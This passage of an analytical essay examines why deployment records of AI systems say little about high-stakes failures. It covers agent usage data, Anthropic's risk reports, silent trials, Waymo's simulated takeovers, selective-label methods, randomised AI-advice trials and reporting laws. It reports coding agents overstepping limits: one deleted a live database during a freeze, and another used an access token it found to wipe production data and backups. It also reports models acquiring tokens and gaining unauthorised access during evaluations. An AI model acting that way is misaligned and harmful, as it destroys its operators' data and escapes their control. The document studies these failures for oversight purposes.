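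The sources measure different things, so the exact ranking means little. Downloads overstate software's share because developers install tools this way more often than other people do. On Smithery, a registry that also counts uses, computing tools made up about 80% of use. But in every source, computing's share is at least 16 times its share of the world's jobs.

Software can be high-stakes, as in hospitals and banks, but developers keep much of agents' work low-stakes by choosing what to delegate. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers working on companies' live software usually gave agents only small, well-defined tasks. One described runs of a "few dozen seconds to a minute", while agents working on prototypes ran for longer, 20 to 25 minutes in one case. The interviews can't show how common this is, but where developers do work this way,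 the record of agents' longest unsupervised runs comes from code where mistakes matter least.

### Why agents started with software

Anthropic says agent use is concentrated in software because engineers were the first to build and use agents on a large scale, and because code is comparatively easy to check. Checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort. Programmers can also usually undo an agent's mistake by restoring an earlier version of the code, which isn't possible once an agent has sent an email.

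Anthropic doesn't mention liability, and the evidence that it plays a part is weak. If fear of lawsuits kept agents out of high-stakes fields, few organisations should be using them in banking or legal work. Stein cites a survey of 306 practitioners, 69 of whom supplied its figures on where agents are used. Of those 69, 48% reported agents for technology, 44% for finance and banking, and 17% for legal compliance. The sample is small, and the finance and legal agents may only prepare internal documents. The survey is compatible with the call data, because a bank can deploy an agent that makes very few calls.

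The same survey found that 68% of those deploying agents typically let them take at most ten steps before a human intervened. Fear of liability or distrust of the agent could explain such a limit, but a survey of working practices can't separate the two.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which the agent was not supposed to change anything, but the freeze was evidently only a text instruction to the model that nothing in the software enforced.

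A similar failure hit PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in late April 2026. An agent in the coding program Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with account credentials. According to Gizmochina, it searched the code without asking for help, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume belonging to the live database. The deletion took nine seconds.

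The hosting company, Railway, allowed the same command to wipe the backups too, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours and disrupted PocketOS's customers (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). Railway's chief executive later helped to restore the data (*AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds*, 2026).

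PocketOS had given the agent a low-stakes task in a low-stakes environment. The stakes rose because the agent could get hold of a powerful token. An operator can keep a diagnostic program away from dangerous cases by not sending it any, but an agent can reach a high-stakes system that nobody assigned to it. Sorting an agent's record by task may therefore classify some of its most dangerous actions as low-stakes.

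Earlier sessions would have given little warning of this accident, which required a blocked task, a token the agent could find, and a host that deleted backups along with the data. A thousand sessions without a token within reach provide no evidence about what an agent does when it finds one. The relevant figure is how often agents have been blocked with such a token within reach, and nobody has published it.

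However, Anthropic's tests and pilot use had revealed the underlying tendency. Its February 2026 risk report repeats findings from before Opus 4.6's release that the model was at times "overly agentic or eager" and took risky actions without asking permission. Staff had also seen "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens". Anthropic found the model less likely than earlier ones to take directly destructive actions. Someone who read these findings in February could have predicted that an agent would use a token without permission, but probably not that the backups would be lost.

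Each case became public because the founder who suffered the loss posted about it. A company that restored its data from a backup would have had less reason to post.

### Approving less and interrupting more

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work the agent does on its own), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are still watching, but have switched from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong.

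That is sensible for most coding, because a user who notices a bad edit can reverse it, but it is a poor defence against irreversible actions. Hardly anyone could have noticed the PocketOS deletion and stopped it within nine seconds. A habit that works well on the 99.2% of actions that appear reversible may therefore fail on the other 0.8%, and a user could go through hundreds of sessions without finding out.

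*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) defines "calibration debt" as the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Kasneci and Kasneci argue that repeated satisfactory use can raise reliance too far, while severe failures are too rare to bring it back down. The paper is conceptual and has no measurements, but Anthropic describes something similar among its own employees. In its February risk report, Anthropic calls employees' review of Claude Code's commands weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, and says the likely reason is that reviewers almost never find anything malicious and so become less careful.

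### How Anthropic uses its deployment history

The February report uses deployment history to argue that Opus 4.6 is unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals". Anthropic uses this term for goals that a model would pursue consistently across many kinds of work and that could lead it to commit catastrophic sabotage. The term does not cover honest mistakes, such as a bungled deletion.

The argument starts from the models before Opus 4.6. Anthropic had deployed them "widely enough, including in relatively high-stakes use cases", that it would probably have seen warning signs if any of them had such goals, and it saw none. Opus 4.6 resembles its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and capabilities, so it probably lacks such goals too.

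A long record in coding is real evidence against a goal that a model pursues everywhere, because such a goal should affect its coding as well as its work for governments. The record is much weaker evidence against a goal that appears only in certain situations. If a model would misbehave only when advising on military decisions, its coding tasks would not reveal this, however many it completed. Anthropic accepts that its case against this kind of misalignment is weaker and depends more on which scenarios it tests.

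The record covers some domains much better than others:

- **Work inside Anthropic.** The company can observe this most closely. For more than 90% of employees, an automated supervisor checks at least a tenth of Claude Code's edits and commands. It flags about 10,000 items a week, and after further automatic filtering a researcher reads summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts.
- **Work for outside customers.** Anthropic says that it knows less about the precise nature of this use. The API sample suggests that about half the actions are in software.
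- **National security.** Claude Gov, a version for users with security clearances, runs on classified networks, and Anthropic did not monitor its use.

The last of these matters because the report's list of dangers includes a model sabotaging decisions inside a major government. The passage on deployment history doesn't name or count its "relatively high-stakes" uses, so readers can't tell how much of the record comes from work where sabotage would do the most damage.

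Anthropic acknowledges that the argument has other limits. It depends on a similar predecessor, so it can't show that all future models will be safe. It would also fail for a model that hid its goals for fear of getting caught, though Anthropic considers that very unlikely for models as capable as those it had at the time. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) applied the same reasoning to Claude Mythos Preview but gave it less weight, because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between earlier releases. That adjustment was right, and Anthropic was also using the new model more autonomously, which made the old record less relevant.

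### One line of evidence beside testing

Anthropic can reply that the February report combines deployment history with tests, analysis of the model's internal workings and limits on what the model can do unnoticed. The report says that none of its claims is enough on its own.

Evidence from real use is also valuable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment, so tests alone can miss dangerous capabilities. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had the same worry when it reviewed Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6, and it knew that the company's alignment assessment had missed some minor misaligned behaviour. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

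A clean record in real use is stronger evidence of safety if that use was likely to reveal a problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 5% chance of having dangerous goals and that tests would miss them 20% of the time. If the model passes the tests, the chance falls to about 1%. If real use would also have exposed half of the cases that the tests missed, a clean record lowers the chance to about 0.5%. But if real use would have exposed only one in twenty, because the goals matter only in rare situations or because nobody was looking, the chance stays at about 1%.

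Later events suggest that warning signs can go unnoticed for months. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by searching about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The search missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident. It involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and had happened in January, before the February report.

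The February argument relies on Anthropic noticing warning signs, but in these incidents it overlooked serious misbehaviour in its own evaluations until it went looking for it. The incidents don't refute the argument, because they happened in evaluations rather than in customer use, the January one did not involve an earlier model, and unauthorised access doesn't prove a coherent hidden goal.

In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In a later system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the four cybersecurity incidents. Millions of ordinary coding sessions had not prompted that change.

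## Ways to observe the missing failures

Anthropic found its cybersecurity incidents by searching old transcripts, but this method can reveal only what a system did where someone had let it run. Other methods collect evidence on high-stakes work without exposing people to the full risk of a system's mistakes. Changes to the law can also help by making it less risky for people to report failures they see.

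### Answers that nobody acts on

In a silent trial, a system gives an answer on each live case, but researchers hide the answers from staff and later compare them with what happened. A wrong answer harms no one, so researchers can test the system on cases that a cautious hospital would never let it handle. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a children's hospital silently ran a model for six months on all 1,052 admissions to its heart services, without selecting the easy patients.

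Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys. The swelling often goes away by itself, but some infants have an obstruction that needs surgery. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 on held-back images from its original data, but only 0.50, no better than chance, in a silent trial on 523 kidneys in 2020. It classified every kidney in the trial as obstructed, including the 387 that were not. If doctors had trusted it, many of those infants could have had needless tests with catheters and radioactive tracers.

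The researchers first suspected that the new patients were younger and had obstructions on a different side. Giving the model each infant's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The model had been trained on processed JPEGs, and the new images were PNGs. Saving them as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. After retraining, the model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial, where it caught 97% of obstructed kidneys and correctly cleared 54% of the others.

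That 97% comes from only 28 children with obstructions, some of whom had several scans. It also depends on the surgeons, because the researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually needed an operation. If the surgeons and the model both missed an obstruction, the researchers counted the model's answer as correct. A silent trial also can't show whether doctors would follow bad advice or ignore good advice.

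*Transforming sepsis management* raises an ethical problem with silent trials, in which a system may spot a patient in danger while nobody passes on the warning. Hospitals have little guidance on such questions. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds that methods for these trials vary widely and have no agreed standard. Melissa McCradden, one of the kidney study's researchers, leads a project to write a standard and would like silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

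### Replaying a driver's takeover

When a safety driver takes over from a self-driving car, nobody sees what the car would have done next. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) used simulation to estimate this for takeovers during 6.1 million test miles around Phoenix in 2019.

Each simulation started from the car's position, speed and sensor data at the moment of the takeover, and ran the same version of the software. If the simulated car crossed the recorded path of another road user, Waymo replaced that path with a model of how a person would brake or swerve, because the other person might have reacted and avoided a collision. If the two still collided, Waymo estimated the severity from their speeds and the angle of impact.

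More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, but 27 did. Waymo's cars also had 20 real contacts, including one during 65,000 miles with no driver. Two of the real contacts would have been worse without a takeover, so the study counts them as simulated:

| Expected severity | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury | 14 | 16 |
| Some chance of injury, no airbag deployed | 1 | 8 |
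| Some chance of injury, airbag deployed | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury | 0 | 0 |

Thirteen of the 17 events with some chance of injury came from simulations, compared with 16 of the 30 harmless ones. Because the drivers' corrections had prevented the simulated contacts from happening on the road, a record of real contacts alone would have missed a larger share of the serious events than of the trivial ones.

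The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they look. By the rule of three, the rate of severe crashes could still be one per 2 million miles, roughly five times the rate of serious-injury crashes in Waymo's later benchmark for Phoenix's human drivers. The zeros also depend on the simulation. One simulated crash, in which a driver turned left across the car's path, came close to the threshold for severe injury. Waymo gave each modelled person a single reaction, although real people vary, and outsiders can't check the models because they are proprietary. The study also didn't cover heavy rain or roads with speed limits above 45 mph.

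*Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues) later provided a rough check on the simulations by examining a million miles driven with nobody behind the wheel. Two crashes were serious enough to compare with a national database of tow-away crashes, while the replay study implied about 1.3 airbag crashes per million miles. The two studies measure different things in partly different places, and two crashes are very few, but the result gives no reason to think the simulations were far too optimistic.

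### Lenient and strict judges

A silent trial works for kidneys because an obstruction exists whether or not anyone believes the model. In a bail hearing, however, researchers can see whether a defendant reoffends or misses a court date only if the judge releases them. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*.

Some AI errors also go unobserved in lending. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. When a loan officer approved someone the AI would have refused, repayment records showed who was right. When the officer refused someone the AI would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record.

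Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution for bail uses the fact that some judges release more people than others. With invented numbers, it works like this:

1. Check that the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so that every judge sees a similar mix of defendants.
2. Find the most lenient judge. Suppose this judge released 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of them missed their court date.
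3. Have the program rank those 900 by risk and detain, on paper, the 100 it considers riskiest. That leaves 800 released.
4. Look up what the 100 actually did. If 40 of them missed court, the program would have had 50 failures instead of 90.
5. Compare this with a stricter judge who released 800 of 1,000 defendants. If 64 of those missed court, the program did better while releasing just as many people.

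Every outcome in the calculation is real, because the program only detains people whom the lenient judge released. For the same reason, the method can't test a program that would release 95% of defendants. It also assumes that the program would detain the 100 people whom the lenient judge detained.

The method fails if the court sends difficult cases to particular judges, or if all the judges are equally lenient. It is unreliable if the most lenient judge has heard few cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge's leniency doesn't fully determine who goes free, because defendants may stay in jail if they can't pay the bail the judge has set.

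The same idea can help when people keep AI away from hard cases. Suppose a hospital assigns patients to doctors by rota, and two doctors see 10,000 patients each. The cautious doctor lets the AI calculate doses for the easiest 5,000 patients, and it makes 20 errors (0.4%). The keen doctor lets it handle 9,000, including the same kinds of easy case, and it makes 90 errors (1%). The extra 4,000 patients account for about 70 errors, an error rate of 1.75%. The AI fails more than four times as often on the kinds of case the cautious doctor withheld as on the easy ones.

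But the keen doctor also kept 1,000 patients away from the AI, and the comparison gives no evidence about them. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that the usual corrections assume every case had some chance of a recorded outcome, which is false if the law makes some offenders ineligible for bail. It proposes treating the experts' consistent choice as the right answer. If every doctor withholds AI from newborns, the equivalent would be to assume that the AI would fail on them. That assumption is prudent for a hospital, but it doesn't show how the AI would perform.

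### Randomised trials of AI advice

Randomisation can solve part of the problem while a human still makes every decision. Suppose researchers assign 2,000 bail hearings at random, so that judges see an AI's advice in half of them. Judges detain 250 people in each group. Among those released, 100 reoffend in the group without advice and 80 in the group with it. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would reoffend if released. Researchers can therefore infer, without knowing how many of the detained would have reoffended, that judges with advice must have detained about 20 more people who would have reoffended and 20 fewer who would not.

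Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used this reasoning in a real trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit, with advice from a risk score based on age and criminal history. Seeing the score raised the judge's agreement with its recommendation from about 70% to 75.5%, but did not make the judge's decisions more accurate.

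The trial even let the researchers draw some conclusions about using the score without a judge. In the 948 hearings where the judge saw the score, it recommended release without a deposit for only 70 people on whom the judge imposed cash bail. Even with worst-case bounds on ambiguous cases like these, the researchers could conclude that the score alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime. It was too harsh, recommending cash bail more often than the judge did for people who would have caused no trouble. If it had been more lenient than the judge, there would have been many more ambiguous cases and the bounds would have been much wider.

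*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a larger trial of AI advice in Kenya. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without OpenAI's GPT-4o, which checked clinicians' notes as they typed and warned them of possible mistakes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

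Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The difference could easily be chance. If the groups were about equal in size, the AI's true effect on the failure rate could be anything from a fall of 0.4 percentage points to a rise of 0.8, and the range is wider because outcomes for patients of the same clinician are not independent. Reviewers rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group more highly. In an earlier study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) found 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool across 39,849 visits. Someone who saw only the error counts would probably have expected patients to do better.

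The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the tool safe. No serious adverse event was linked to it, which by the rule of three puts the rate below about 1 in 1,600 patients. However, clinicians could reject the tool's advice, so this result doesn't show how safe the advice is on its own. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts, but not all, safe and appropriate. The follow-up of fourteen days was also short. A clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that without the AI, a child who may need surgery would have gone home undiagnosed. Harm from a miss like that might not appear for months.

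Another design exposes patients to even less risk. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two Nigerian clinics write a care plan, then gave them feedback from a language model and let them revise it. A physician on site examined and treated the same patients and judged the plans without knowing which ones the AI had influenced. Laboratory tests provided a further check. Because the physician treated the patients, a bad plan didn't have to affect their care, but the study couldn't observe what the plans would have done to them.

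Trials like these are rare. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes a study of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States. Researchers had evaluated only three of them for clinical effectiveness. Trials also have a selection problem. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues) reviews 86 trials, concentrated in gastroenterology and radiology, of which 81% reported a positive main result. A hospital can't assume the same success rate in specialties with few trials.

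### Legal protection in exchange for data

Trials measure failures that researchers plan to look for. Someone who sees any other kind of failure has to report it, and may fear punishment or a lawsuit for doing so.

American aviation faced this problem in 1974, when an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. That airline had warned its own pilots but not those at other airlines. The aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names from them, and the regulator waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

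Regulatory sandboxes and safe harbours offer companies a similar exchange. A sandbox relaxes some rules for a supervised trial, as in Utah's staged prescribing pilots. A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, proposed in June 2025, would create one for AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use in their work.

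| Arrangement | Protection | What the protected party provides | Can an injured person still sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation reporting | No penalty from the regulator for unintentional violations | A confidential account of the event | Yes |
| Sandboxes under the EU AI Act | No administrative fines for companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith | Supervised testing | Yes |
| Utah's prescribing pilots | Exemption from some state rules | Staged reviews of the AI's decisions | Yes |
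| RISE bill | Immunity for developers from many lawsuits over errors | Published documents about the model and its limits | Mainly the professional who used it |

The best evidence that protection raises reporting comes from Denmark. A 2001 law made aviation reports confidential and largely exempted people who reported their own mistakes from punishment. Air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and they filed more than 900 in the first year under the law. Mistakes can't have become 60 times as common, so nearly all of the increase must have come from people reporting more of them. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so protection may not explain the whole increase.

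Protecting people who report failures does little when nobody recognises a failure. Federal investigators estimated in 2012 that American hospitals' internal reporting systems captured only 14% of the harm that Medicare patients suffered in hospital, often because staff didn't think of an event as something to report. A sepsis alert that never appears would be just as easy to overlook. Voluntary reports, like the incident databases, also lack a measure of exposure.

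The main objection to protecting companies from liability is that it weakens their reason to take care. Suppose a developer could spend $1 million on tests that would prevent ten injuries, each of which would cost it $200,000 in damages. Facing $2 million in claims, it would pay for the tests. With full immunity, it would save money by skipping them, and the ten injured people would bear the cost unless they could recover it from someone else. Under the RISE bill, that would usually mean suing the doctor, who may have had no way to detect the fault. The bill withholds immunity from reckless developers, but ordinary carelessness can injure people too.

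The objection is much weaker if the law protects the report rather than the company. A law can stop lawyers from using a confidential report in court while leaving injured people free to sue on other evidence. American law already does roughly this for safety information that hospitals send to approved organisations. A no-fault scheme like the vaccine programme could compensate people who would struggle to prove their case.

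Any such bargain should also produce useful data. The RISE bill would require documents about a model but not a running count of its uses and failures, which insurers and researchers lack. Sandboxes provide better counts, but companies choose what to test in them, and Nolla chose acne, where the stakes are low.

### Five questions to ask about a reliability claim

Lin and colleagues recommend starting with the claim someone wants to make, rather than the available data, and then asking what evidence it needs. For example, a supplier might tell the imaginary hospital that its model is "99.9% reliable in patient communication", based on two million messages.

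1. **What use does the claim cover?** "Patient communication" includes appointment reminders and drug doses. The hospital plans to use the model for both, with doses making up 30% of messages.
2. **How much of that use is in the record?** All two million messages were reminders, so the record covers 70% of the planned use and none of the doses.
3. **Who corrected errors?** Clerks read every reminder and caught four errors in five. Without them, the error rate would have been 0.5% rather than 0.1%.
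4. **Which outcomes did the supplier count?** It counted only complaints, and patients complained about half of the errors that reached them. That doubles the rate again, to 1%.
5. **What is the worst case for the rest?** If the model got every dose wrong, the overall error rate would be 0.7 × 1% + 30%, or 30.7%. The supplier may have good reasons to think that the real figure is far lower, but those reasons have to come from evidence about doses.
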